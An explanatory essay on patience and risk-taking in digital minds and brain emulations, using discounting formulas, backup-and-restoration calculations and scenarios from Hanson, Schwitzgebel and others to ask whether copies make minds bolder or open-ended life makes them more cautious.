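# Patience and Risk-Taking in Digital Minds and Brain Emulations

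## What patience and risk tolerance are, and how digital minds differ from people

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an emulation, made by scanning a particular human brain and simulating its parts, or it may arise another way, as a sufficiently capable AI system might. Patience, in the economist's sense, is willingness to wait for a larger reward, and risk tolerance is willingness to gamble for one. People developed both as creatures that age, die once and cannot return to an earlier state. Software need not share those limits, and writers on the subject disagree about whether a digital mind without them would take more or fewer risks, and whether it would wait longer for rewards.

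A year's work at a dangerous chemical plant might pay £120,000 at the end of the year, against £80,000 for safe work, and carry a 2% chance of a fatal accident. An emulation that works there through a robot, with its computer on site, has the same 2% chance of being destroyed, but a copy of its state from the night before is stored in another city. If it regards a restart from that copy as survival, it would lose only a day's memories in an accident, and it should take the job for much less than a person would. If it regards the copy as somebody else, it risks death as a person does, with perhaps centuries to lose instead of forty years, and it should ask for more than a person would. Or it may just feel about the danger as its human original did. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would also experience a century of waiting before it was paid.

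### Discounting the future

Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* defines the discount factor as the most a chooser would give up today for one extra unit later. Someone who would give up at most £96 today for £100 next year has a discount factor of 0.96. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a reward loses value to the chooser because it comes later, which is about 4.2% in this example.

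Several things can produce that rate. Pure time preference, written δ, is plain impatience, the part that remains after taking out the chance of dying and expected changes in wealth. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a mind permanently ends, given that it has lasted so far. The remaining part comes from growing richer, since an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists write this part as ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption and η measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. The Ramsey formula, from a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, is r = δ + ηg. With the hazard rate added it becomes

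r = δ + h + ηg

The terms add because each discounts a future reward by an exponential factor, and multiplying the factors adds their exponents. With a constant hazard, the chance of still existing after t years is about e^(−ht). Impatience multiplies the value of a reward at that date by e^(−δt), and growing wealth multiplies it by e^(−ηgt). The hazard term applies only to rewards that the chooser must exist to enjoy, so a parent saving for a child would leave some of it out.

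Governments use a similar sum to judge public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) gives the British values: 0.5% for pure time preference, 1.0% for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% for the wealth effect (η of 1 times growth of 2%). At the total rate of 3.5%, £100 due in thirty years counts for £35.63 today. All of these values are debatable. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommended 3%, with growth lowered to 1.5% and η raised to 1.25. At that η, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. The Treasury has since announced a cut to 3%, according to WDEZ.

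The risk term in a government's discount rate differs from an individual's hazard rate. Freeman and Groom object that the current British figure combines existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts, and they advise leaving out individual mortality. For an individual's own choices, however, individual mortality is the relevant hazard.

Suppose a person discounts the future using the British figures: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the yearly chance of dying and 2% for the wealth effect. Removing the chance of dying lowers the rate from 3.5% to 2.5% and raises the present value of that £100 from £35.63 to £47.67. But if the person also expects consumption to grow at 4% instead of 2%, the rate rises to 4.5% and the present value falls to £26.70. Faster expected growth can therefore more than offset the effect of removing the risk of death. For the same reason,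 we can't infer a mind's pure time preference from its refusal to wait alone, since it may be impatient, in danger or expecting to become richer.

So far the rate has been the same for every year of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in which the rate is steep for short delays and shallow for long ones. One common form divides a reward by (1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. With k at 0.25 a year, and an exponential chooser at 25% a year for comparison, the values today are:

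| Reward | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| £100 now | £100.00 | £100.00 |
| £120 in 1 year | £96.00 | £96.00 |
| £100 in 10 years | £10.74 | £28.57 |
| £120 in 11 years | £10.31 | £32.00 |

The exponential chooser takes the smaller, earlier sum in both pairs. The hyperbolic chooser takes £100 now over £120 next year, but plans to wait for the £120 when the same choice is a decade away. Ten years later, the hyperbolic chooser faces the first choice again and takes the £100. Traeger, in an encyclopedia overview of discounting, attributes such inconsistent choices to pure time preference that varies with time. A falling discount rate can also reflect uncertainty rather than weakness of will. HM Treasury lowers its rate to 3.0% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75 because nobody knows what growth and the other inputs will be that far ahead.

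### Risk to money and risk to life

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. The textbook account derives it from a concave utility function, a curve relating wealth to wellbeing that flattens as wealth rises, so that losing £1,000 hurts more than gaining £1,000 helps. For example, suppose a mind's wellbeing is the logarithm of its wealth, and a coin toss will leave it with either £50,000 or £200,000. The average outcome is £125,000, but the mind's average wellbeing is the same as if it had £100,000 for sure, because √(50,000 × 200,000) = 100,000. This £100,000 is called the certainty equivalent, and the mind would give up as much as £25,000 of average payoff to avoid the toss. Logarithmic utility is also the case where η equals 1 in the Ramsey formula. On the textbook account, the same number determines both how much a mind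 dislikes gambles and how much the expectation of being richer reduces its willingness to save.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) treats attitudes to risk as separate from the value of the outcomes, so the curvature of a utility function doesn't fully capture them. It cites a well-known pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility curve fits both choices. If the utility of nothing is set at zero, the first choice requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the reverse. People seem to value certainty for its own sake, and a digital mind might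 or might not do the same.

Aversion to losing money is also a different thing from aversion to dying. The curve over wealth describes a chooser who is alive to be rich or poor. What matters in the chemical plant is the gap between being alive on ordinary pay and being dead. Call the gap D, measured in the units of logarithmic utility, and the chance of death p. The dangerous job is worth taking if

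(1 − p) × ln(dangerous pay ÷ safe pay) > p × D

With p at 2% and safe pay of £80,000, a worker with a D of 10 needs about £98,000 to take the job. A worker with a D of 30 needs about £148,000 and turns it down. Both would give the same answers to every question about coin tosses for money. If a mind trusts its backup, having one changes D but not the curve over wealth. A longer future may raise D.

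Life and health also lose less value with delay than money does. HM Treasury discounts them at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%, leaving out the wealth effect because an extra year of life does not lose its value when incomes rise. A benefit thirty years away keeps 64% of its value if it is health and 36% if it is money. Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate and let the money value of health rise by about 2% a year, which gives nearly the same result. Under either method, a mind could be quite unwilling to lock up its savings for a century and still care a good deal about being alive at the end of it.

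### Independent and shared risk

Independent risk, such as disk failure, affects each individual or copy separately, while shared risk, such as a flaw in software they all run, affects all of them at once. Economists call these idiosyncratic and aggregate risk. If 1,000 copies of a mind each have a 1% chance of destruction this year, the expected loss is ten copies whether the risk is independent or shared. With independent risk, about ten copies will be destroyed, and the chance of losing all of them is negligible. With shared risk, there is a 99% chance that no copies are destroyed and a 1% chance that all of them are.

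Spreading risk helps only when the risks are independent. For the same reason, Freeman and Groom reject the Arrow–Lind theorem, an old argument that a government with enough separate projects can ignore the risk of each. Most projects do badly when the whole economy does, so they add 1% to the discount rate. For projects whose benefits come in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, they subtract 0.5%.

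Copies of a digital mind may be unusually exposed to shared risk because they have the same weaknesses. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that cyberattacks may lend themselves to hitting many targets at once, and that much of the expected damage could come from rare, very large events.

### Operations on a digital mind

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Holden Karnofsky's explainer on simulated people, attributes most of their strangeness to software's ability to be copied and run at different speeds. The operations below are relevant to patience and risk, and each is listed with its nearest equivalent for today's language models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

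| Operation | What it does | Language models today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Starts another running mind from the same state | Routine: many instances run from one set of weights |
| Backup | Stores a state from which the mind can restart after destruction | Routine for weights, less so for the state of a particular conversation |
| Reset | Returns a running mind to an earlier state, so that it loses what it learned since | A fresh conversation without saved memory comes close |
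| Pausing | Stops the computation and later resumes from the same point | Happens between one user message and the next |
| Change of running speed | Alters how much experienced time fits into an hour of clock time | Output speed varies with hardware; nobody knows whether experience goes with it |
| Deletion | Erases every stored state | Possible, but distinct from withdrawing a model from service |

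A retired model is not necessarily deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3, a model from 2024, on January 5, 2026, but announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users could keep talking to it. The promise covers weights, which do not store what an instance picked up in a conversation. Bostrom and Shulman would also store the full state of each instance when it ends, or at least the inputs and random seeds needed to rebuild that state exactly. They think about 0.1% of the cost of running a system might be reasonable to spend on this.

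For emulations of people, every row of the table is hypothetical. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put human emulation at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, and 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been fully proofread. They also distinguish simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes. This distinction matters for predicting choices, because a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the diarist's opinions about danger and still choose quite differently in a situation the diary never covered.

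If emulations arrive, they will be non-mortal only in the sense that they do not age, so their yearly risk of death need not rise over time as a person's does. But a constant risk of 0.1% a year still gives an average life of 1,000 years and less than one chance in 20,000 of reaching 10,000. Emulations could be lost to fire, or to a business decision. In the future that Cold Takes imagines, digital people live on rented servers, and the owner may stop running them when the contract expires.

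Bostrom and Shulman hold that experienced time rises in proportion to computing speed. For a mind running at a hundred times human speed, a risk of 1% per calendar year is therefore roughly 0.01% per experienced year. They also warn that wars, revolutions and expropriations might happen at digital speed too, in which case someone living an ordinary human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them.

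Experts disagree about whether any such mind would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who think only living systems can be conscious, from functionalists, who think the right causal organisation is enough. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) leans towards functionalism but grants that there is nothing close to an orthodox theory. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was 90% that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, though the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. We can study how a digital mind would choose without settling this dispute. As Cold Takes points out, duplicates of people that lacked consciousness would still believe they had it. They would still work and pursue the things they cared about, and would face choices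 such as whether to take the job at the plant.

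## The case that backups and copies make minds bolder

With a backup that it trusts, the emulation at the chemical plant risks only a day's memories. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an emulation, which he then called an upload, that could copy itself for a venture with a small chance of a very large payoff. The venture would probably fail, and the copy would run out of money and face eviction from its brain and body. Hanson supposes that many people would turn this down because they dislike the idea of dying that way. Others would think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only their experiences since the copying. He expects selection to favour the more relaxed attitude.

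The comparison between a failed copy and a forgotten night at a party has some force. Someone who remembers nothing after ten o'clock was still awake at midnight, but nobody treats the lost hours as a death. If a copy's failure amounts to no more than that, refusing a good gamble to avoid it would be a mistake. But a copy that spends six years building a business before it goes bankrupt has made friends and changed its mind about things, so more is lost when it ends than when someone forgets an evening. Hanson also allows that many people would keep the ordinary fear of death. His argument shows what a mind could sensibly risk if it saw its copies in a certain way, but not how many minds would see them that way.

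The same reasoning applies to bodily danger. After an accident, an emulation could install its latest backup in a new brain and body, which Hanson says would mean near immortality for those who could afford it. Soldiers with recent backups would not need to fear death, and their commanders would need to fear only losing equipment, since the soldiers' experience and skills would survive.

### Copies made for a day's work

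Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy in which such endings are routine. Emulations, or "ems", do almost all the work, and most of it is done by short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs. An em splits off a spur at the start of the workday, and the spur retires or ends by the end of the day. Many spur tasks take about an hour of experienced time.

The tasks are short because workers tire. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* (2016), Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so a worker needs roughly a tenth of the day for breaks. In Alexander's example, an employer copies a surgeon after a good night's sleep, lets the copy operate until it tires, then deletes it and starts again from the rested version. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three,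 though their employers lose whatever the spurs learn from the work.

Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, not as a death. "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well," he writes in a passage quoted in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. Erasing every copy of a trained em might be a great loss, but erasing a single copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. The reviewer expects copies to resist erasure more than Hanson predicts. In Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, a temporary copy is told that it will lose only a day but still suspects that it is dying.

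Spurs are relevant to risk because their memories are certain to be lost. A mind that gives up a day's memories in exchange for a day's work has no obvious reason to refuse a 2% chance of the same loss for an extra £40,000. But a spur's original keeps running the whole time, whereas a backup has to be started by somebody, who may fail to do it.

Alexander's review also gives a more extreme example, in which thousands of copies pool their retirement savings and then all disappear except one chosen at random. If 1,000 copies had saved £1,000 each, the survivor would retire on £1 million, and each copy would face a 99.9% chance of disappearing. An em that cared only about the family of copies might consider this a sensible way to fund retirement. But the party comparison doesn't help much here, because these copies have spent whole careers apart and each would lose far more than an evening.

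### What a backed-up mind stands to lose

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with humanlike emotions and a robot body, who pays for an expensive backup once a year. A parachuting accident destroys her, and a week later a new Shriya is restored from a backup five months old. To her, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Her partner tells her the main things she missed, and she has to retake a knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares her to the video game character Mario, who "dies" by returning to a save point, and suggests that this may be why she was "so willing to parachute".

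How willing she should be depends on four quantities. Let V be the value of the life a mind still has ahead of it, m the value of what it has lost since the last backup, and R the cost of restoring it. Let q be the chance that restoration works, given that something has destroyed the running mind. The expected loss on destruction is then

L = q(m + R) + (1 − q)V

We can measure V, m and R in years of life. Suppose a mind has 40 years ahead of it, its backup is a week old, restoration works 99% of the time and costs nothing. The lost week contributes 0.99 × 0.019, or about 0.02 years. The chance of failure contributes 0.01 × 40, or 0.40 years. The total is about 0.42 years, and about 95% of it comes from the chance that restoration fails. The same calculation for other backups, again with V at 40 years and R at zero, gives:

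| Age of backup | Chance that restoration works | Expected loss on destruction |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | – | 40 years |
| 1 week | 99% | 0.42 years |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 0.40 years |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 0.06 years |
| 5 months | 99% | 0.81 years |
| 10 years | 99% | 10.3 years |
| 30 years | 99% | 30.1 years |

Hanson calculates that ems could afford to store a copy at least every five minutes of experienced time. Moving from weekly to five-minute backups would reduce this mind's expected loss by about a week, while cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce it by more than four months. A mind that wanted to live boldly should therefore pay to test its backups before paying for more frequent ones.

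Backups greatly reduce the extra pay workers need to take a dangerous job. In the plant example, D stood for the gap between being alive on ordinary pay and being dead. The week-old backup shrinks the loss to about 1% of its former size. If D shrinks in proportion, the worker with a D of 10, who needed about £98,000 to leave a safe job at £80,000, would need only about £80,170. The worker with a D of 30, who refused the dangerous job at £120,000, would take it for about £80,500.

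These figures are for one accident, and a mind that takes accidents lightly may have many. After twenty accidents, the chance that at least one restart has failed is 18%. q also depends on what caused the destruction. A fall from an aeroplane doesn't damage a backup in another city, but a war that wrecks data centres might leave only a 20% chance of restoration, which would raise the expected loss to 32 years. Bostrom and Shulman worried about this kind of shared risk from cyberattacks. Hanson similarly says that ems need not fear death but would still fear the destruction of war.

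A mind can also be wrong about q. Schwitzgebel imagines a Dr. Evil who secretly deletes Shriya's backup, and holds that this wrongs her even if she never needs the backup and never finds out. She would keep jumping out of aeroplanes in the belief that she was risking a few months, when she was risking everything.

### Old backups

Schwitzgebel varies the story by making the backup older. If Shriya had been unable to afford one for ten years, the restart would replace the thirty-five-year-old with her twenty-five-year-old self. If the last backup dated from age five, the new Shriya would probably grow into a very different person, and the accident would be much more like a death. In the last two rows of the table, which correspond to these cases, a lost year of the past counts the same as a lost year of the future. This is crude, because a past year may be worth less if little happened in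 it, or more if it was spent raising a child.

In *New in Draft* (2026), Schwitzgebel suggests that the backup's age, its accuracy and the changes since might all reduce to the difference between the mind that died and the mind that replaces it. That difference is close to what connectedness measures, and on this view m could be small even after ten uneventful years. But Schwitzgebel also considers whether living separately might matter in itself. Two duplicates might split, lead nearly identical lives for twenty years and still have nearly identical personalities. The death of one could still be much like an ordinary human death, since that duplicate's spouse arguably loves that duplicate and not the other.

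Either way, boldness should vary with the time since the last backup. On an annual schedule, with the same 99% chance of restoration, Shriya's expected loss rises from 0.40 years just after a backup to 1.39 years just before the next. If she is thinking clearly, she will book her parachute jumps for the week after a backup and become more careful as the next one approaches.

Running speed also matters, because the loss is measured in experienced time. At a hundred times human speed, a week-old backup is almost two experienced years out of date. If a mind with 40 experienced years ahead of it is destroyed, its expected loss is about 2.3 years at that speed, compared with 0.42 at human speed. A faster mind therefore needs correspondingly more frequent backups to be equally bold.

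### Many attempts at the same thing

Apart from helping a mind survive accidents, copies could make it bolder by letting it try many approaches at once. Karnofsky points out that a digital person could copy itself hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem or a skill, then make many copies of the most successful version. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). But if the same factor decides all ten outcomes, the chance stays at 10%.

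Most real cases will lie somewhere between these. Suppose the copies all use one method, which has a 50% chance of being sound, and that each copy has a 20% chance of success if it is. A single copy still succeeds 10% of the time, but the benefit of adding more soon runs out:

| Number of copies | Independent attempts | One method, 50% likely to be sound | One shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
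| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

The average number of successes is the same in every column, one for every ten copies. Extra attempts therefore help most when one success is enough, as with a proof or a skill that the other copies can share. Suppose an attempt costs £5,000 and the first success pays £100,000, while later ones pay nothing. A single attempt makes an average profit of £5,000 but loses money nine times out of ten. Ten independent attempts make an average profit of about £15,000, and at least one succeeds more often than not. Ten attempts that all succeed or fail together lose £40,000 on average, so copies that mistook this shared risk for independent risk would take a gamble they should refuse.

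Copies of one mind are likely to make that mistake because they start with the same training and blind spots. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that a large family of copies might think too much alike to do well at creative work, though he also expected its members to try harder to be different. Schwitzgebel discusses another of Hanson's ideas, in which somebody who cannot decide whom to marry or what stocks to buy creates a thousand duplicates to think it over. If nine hundred of them agree, the original has probably learned what they would have concluded after long thought, but not whether that conclusion is right, because all nine hundred may have made the same error.

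The argument also doesn't favour boldness in every activity. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to want high variance in productivity among trainees and low variance among workers. A family of copies can discard its worst trainees and copy its best, so it benefits from unusual methods even if most fail, but it can't undo a botched operation. The same mind might then experiment freely while it trains for a job and follow the manual once it starts work.

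### Dangers that a backup does not remove

Restarting an em from a backup doesn't restore money it has lost. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages down to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. At that level, a bad investment could leave an em unable to pay for its hardware, and a backup is of little use if nobody can afford to run it. An em could therefore be very cautious with its savings even if it is relaxed about physical risks such as parachuting.

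The law could restore some of the caution that backups remove. Schwitzgebel asks whether the Shriya restored from March should go to prison for a crime the original Shriya committed in July. She could plausibly reply that somebody else did it. If courts accepted this, a mind could break the law and then escape punishment by restarting from an earlier state. Hanson mentions the opposite rule, which would hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does. He also suggests that lenders could refuse to lend to an emulation if any of its copies had defaulted on purpose. Under rules like these, a reckless copy would put all the other copies at risk too.

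Backups may also make other people more willing to risk the mind's body. In Hanson's scenario, commanders have less reason to keep backed-up soldiers out of danger. Schwitzgebel imagines firefighters who can save either two ordinary humans or two minds with seven-month-old backups. He thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans. A backed-up mind might therefore face more danger than an ordinary person without having chosen it.

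Backups make theft a greater danger, since every stored copy is one more thing to steal. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could run millions of duplicates and torture them into working. He expected uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security". They might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in, and without strong cryptography they might be wary of travelling as data. In *The Age of Em*, he still expects most ems to fear theft of their minds, because they could lose secrets and investments as well as be tortured. He adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, which is a reason to think the danger is smaller than it looks.

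We can weigh theft against protection with some invented numbers. A worker has a 2% chance each year of being destroyed and losing 40 years of life. Each backup has an independent 10% chance of failing when needed and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being stolen. A theft produces ten enslaved copies that suffer for 40 years each, and the worker considers a year of enslavement as bad as an ordinary year is good. Leaving out the memories lost since the last backup, the expected loss per year is 0.80 years with no backup, 0.12 with one, 0.09 with two and 0.12 with three, so two backups are best. Hanson's pirates ran millions of copies, though, and if thieves would run more than 180, even a single backup does more harm than good.

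A mind can't easily escape this problem by changing how it thinks about copies. If it regards a restart from a stored copy as its own survival, it has the same reason to regard a stolen copy's torture as its own. If it thinks of copies as other people, it may fear theft less for its own sake, but then its backup doesn't protect it from death. The self-destructing skull makes sense for a mind that takes the first view, which would sacrifice its body and the memories since its last backup to keep a thief from getting a copy.

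## The case that open-ended life makes minds more patient and more careful

A backup gives an emulation no reason to take more risks if the emulation regards that backup as someone else. If such an emulation doesn't age, it will probably still exist when distant rewards arrive, so it should be more willing to wait for them. It would also lose more of a future in a fatal accident, so it should take fewer risks with its life. Economists have worked out both predictions for humans, and the size of each effect depends heavily on how impatient the person was to begin with.

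### How the chance of dying affects patience

The economist Menahem Yaari published the standard model in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). A chooser in this model weights the enjoyment expected at each future date by the chance of being alive to have it. Write s(t) for that chance and u(c(t)) for the enjoyment from consuming c at time t, and let pure impatience shrink the value of that enjoyment by e^(−δt). The chooser maximises

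U = ∫ s(t) e^(−δt) u(c(t)) dt

Someone with a pure time preference of δ who faces a constant hazard rate of death h weights each date t by e^(−(δ+h)t). They therefore act exactly like someone who cannot die but has a pure time preference of δ + h. Removing the risk of death lowers their discount rate from δ + h to δ.

For most people of working age, h is small. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, puts the American death rate at about 0.2% a year at age 40 and below 1% until age 60. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by 33% a year on average, and give about 5% as typical of macroeconomic models. Abolishing death would lower a forty-year-old's rate from 33% to 32.8%, or from 5% to 4.8%. The risk of dying therefore explains very little of why a forty-year-old would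 take £100 now over £120 next year.

An end to ageing raises the value of distant rewards more than that of near ones. If a person's yearly risk of death is 0.2% at age 40 and doubles every eight years, roughly as human mortality does, their chance of reaching 80 is 49%. A mind whose risk stays at 0.2% has a 92% chance of surviving the same forty years, so a reward due at the end of them is worth nearly twice as much to it, while a reward due next year is worth about the same to both.

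Even this extra patience might not show in how a mind spreads its spending over time. Bommier (2009), in *Mortality Decline and Aggregate Wealth Accumulation*, explains that mortality has no effect on the growth of spending in Yaari's model if people can buy fair annuities. An annuity pool pays savers while they live and keeps the money of those who die, so with 3% interest and a 1% annual risk of death, survivors earn about 4%. The extra 1% cancels the impatience that the risk causes, and a mind that escaped the risk would lose both the impatience and the extra return. But annuities work only for independent risks, because a software flaw that deleted every saver in the pool at once would leave no survivors to pay.

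### More years to lose

Stolyarov (2013), an advocate of longer lives, argues in *Life Extension and Risk Aversion* that people become more hesitant to risk death when "they have many more years to lose". Green makes the same prediction as a warning in *Radical Life Extension*. He thinks radical risk aversion would be a likely side effect, and that society needs risk-takers to grow.

To see how strong the effect could be, suppose every year of life brings a benefit v. Discounting each year at δ + h and adding them up gives the value of remaining life:

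V = ∫ v e^(−(δ+h)t) dt = v ÷ (δ + h)

The table shows V, in years' worth of v, before and after the hazard falls from 2% to zero. The last column uses the chemical plant example again, where safe work pays £80,000 and the dangerous job carries a 2% chance of death. Every worker starts with a D of 10, and so needs about £98,000 to take the dangerous job before the hazard falls. D then grows in proportion to V.

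| Pure time preference | V at a 2% hazard | V at no hazard | Pay needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.9 | 3.0 | £99,000 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 20 | £106,000 |
| 2% | 25 | 50 | £120,000 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 200 | £222,000 |
| 0% | 50 | Unlimited | No amount is enough |

A mind as impatient as the average person in the experiments would hardly change its behaviour. With a time preference of 2%, a mind's life is worth twice as much, and it asks for about a fifth more pay. Caution becomes extreme only near the bottom of the table. A perfectly patient mind facing no other risk of death would refuse any job that carried one, however small. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the same mind would have a V of 1,000 and ask for about £4.7 million to take the job. The case for extreme caution therefore depends on a pure time preference close to zero, which a long life does not by itself produce.

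A safer mind also has more reason to remove the dangers that remain. *Death, Tetanus and Aerobics*, a study of health programmes aimed at single diseases, finds that the incentive to prevent one cause of death rises with the chance of surviving the others. *The Value of Health and Longevity* estimates that, because death rates have fallen since 1970, further improvements in health are worth about 18% more. In the formula, with δ at 2%, cutting the hazard from 2% to 1.9% adds 0.6 years to V, while cutting it from 0.1% to zero adds 2.4. The same small improvement is therefore worth almost four times as much to a mind that is already very safe.

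### Whether an endless life has unlimited value

In the bottom row of the table, the ten-thousandth year of life counts as much as the next one. According to *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006), the usual model assumes this attitude because it treats people as neutral about gambles over length of life. Someone with this attitude and no pure time preference would be indifferent between fifty more years for certain and a coin toss between a hundred more years and immediate death, though most people would presumably refuse the toss.

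In the 2007 paper, Bommier allows for such a refusal by passing the total enjoyment of a life, x, through a curve that flattens as x grows. One version is

φ(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) ÷ a

which never rises above 1/a. If each year is worth one unit and a is 5%, no life can be worth more than 20. With a constant hazard, the expected value of life works out at 1 ÷ (a + h), which is what the earlier formula gives for a chooser whose pure time preference is a. A bound on utility therefore does block the unlimited result, but it may still allow a great deal of caution. If a is 0.1%, the ceiling is 1,000 years' worth.

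A low ceiling also has odd consequences. With a at 5%, a guaranteed century of life is worth 19.87 and a guaranteed millennium 20.00, so a mind assured of the century would refuse a 1% risk of immediate death even to gain nine hundred more years. It would be cautious, but the centuries it might lose would add little to its caution.

The same curve changes the prediction about patience. Someone who might die young has a reason to enjoy life early, since the worst outcome is a life that is both short and joyless. Bommier shows that this can produce impatience without any pure time preference. He calculates how much the fall in mortality between 1937 and 1960 would have lowered the discount rate of a thirty-year-old American who discounted at 4% a year in 1937. Yaari's model gives a drop of 0.25 percentage points, while Bommier's version, which uses the curve above, gives 1.74. But in Bommier's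 version the rate rose slightly between 1960 and 2000, even though life expectancy kept rising.

The periods before and after 1960 differ because the reason to enjoy life early depends both on the chance of dying soon and on how much future life an early death would take away. Before 1960, the main change at age 30 was a fall in the chance of dying soon. After 1960, people mostly gained years in old age, so an early death would take more from them.

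A mind that stops ageing at 40 is in the later position. Its risk of dying this year is still 0.2%, but it has far more future to lose. With a = 5% and the mortality pattern used earlier, Bommier's formula gives a discount rate of about 1.1% for the ageing person and 5.2% for the mind that stays at 0.2%. In Yaari's model the two would have the same rate. So open-ended life could make a mind less patient about the near future, if it is averse to gambles over length of life and still in some danger of dying. Bommier also proves that, for any one pattern of mortality, his model can reproduce the saving behaviour that Yaari's predicts, as long as pure time preference is not negative. Testing which model is right therefore requires comparing choosers with different chances of dying.

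### The dangers a digital mind would face

Nobody has mortality tables for digital minds. For humans who no longer age, Green expects homicide and war to account for a growing share of deaths, perhaps nearly all of them. A digital mind would face war too, but it could also end because its owner deletes it, nobody maintains the hardware or software it needs, or its hosting bill goes unpaid. Suppose the yearly chances are 0.5% for deletion, 0.3% for obsolescence, 1% for unpaid hosting and 0.2% for war. The total is 2%, which gives an average remaining life of fifty years, not much more than that of a young adult today.

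A mind can do more to prevent unpaid hosting than to prevent the other hazards. If hosting costs £1,000 a year and savings earn 2% above inflation, a fund of £50,000 would pay the bill indefinitely. Building the fund would halve the total hazard in this example and, with δ at 2%, raise V from 25 to 33 years. Such a mind might save heavily for safety even if it were not at all patient by temperament, so an observer who inferred its discount rate from its savings would underestimate that rate.

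In Growiec and Prettner's model, a selfish person discounts the future for the combined risk of individual death and human extinction, treating the two alike. A family line whose births replace its deaths discounts only for extinction. A mind that cared about its copies as parents care about their children could likewise accept the loss of one copy, but not a war that destroyed them all. Growiec and Prettner also find that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, because people invest less in a future they think is less likely to come. Similarly, a digital mind that expected its owner to delete it within a few years would have little reason to help prevent a war.

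The speed at which a mind runs affects how much of its discounting comes from danger and how much from impatience. The risk of dying in a fire or war depends on calendar time, whereas impatience may depend on how long a wait feels. Suppose the risk of death, h, is 1% per calendar year and impatience, δ, is 2% per experienced year. A mind at human speed then discounts a calendar year at 3%. At a hundred times human speed the rate is 201%, so with continuous compounding £100 due in a year is worth about £13 today. At a tenth of human speed the rate is 1.2%. Making the minds immortal would barely change the fast mind's rate but would cut the slow mind's from 1.2% to 0.2%.

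### When the hazard is unknown

A new kind of mind might not know its own hazard rate. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed how such uncertainty affects discounting, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied his result to artificial agents that learn from rewards. Designers usually make these agents multiply a reward by a fixed factor γ for every step of delay. This rule is right for an agent that knows each step carries the same chance of ending its run. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to a chance of about 1% per step.

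Now suppose the hazard λ is constant but unknown, and the mind considers high values less likely than low ones, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average of this distribution is k. For any given λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). Averaging over the possible values gives

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t) = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

When a mind is uncertain about its hazard, meaning its yearly risk of death, its chance of surviving t years can follow the hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average hazard. With k at 2%, its chance of lasting a century is 33%, compared with 14% for a mind that knows its hazard is exactly 2%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 4.8%, compared with about one in 500 million. The far future counts for more under uncertainty because the hazard may turn out to be very low, and nearly all the long lives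 occur in that case.

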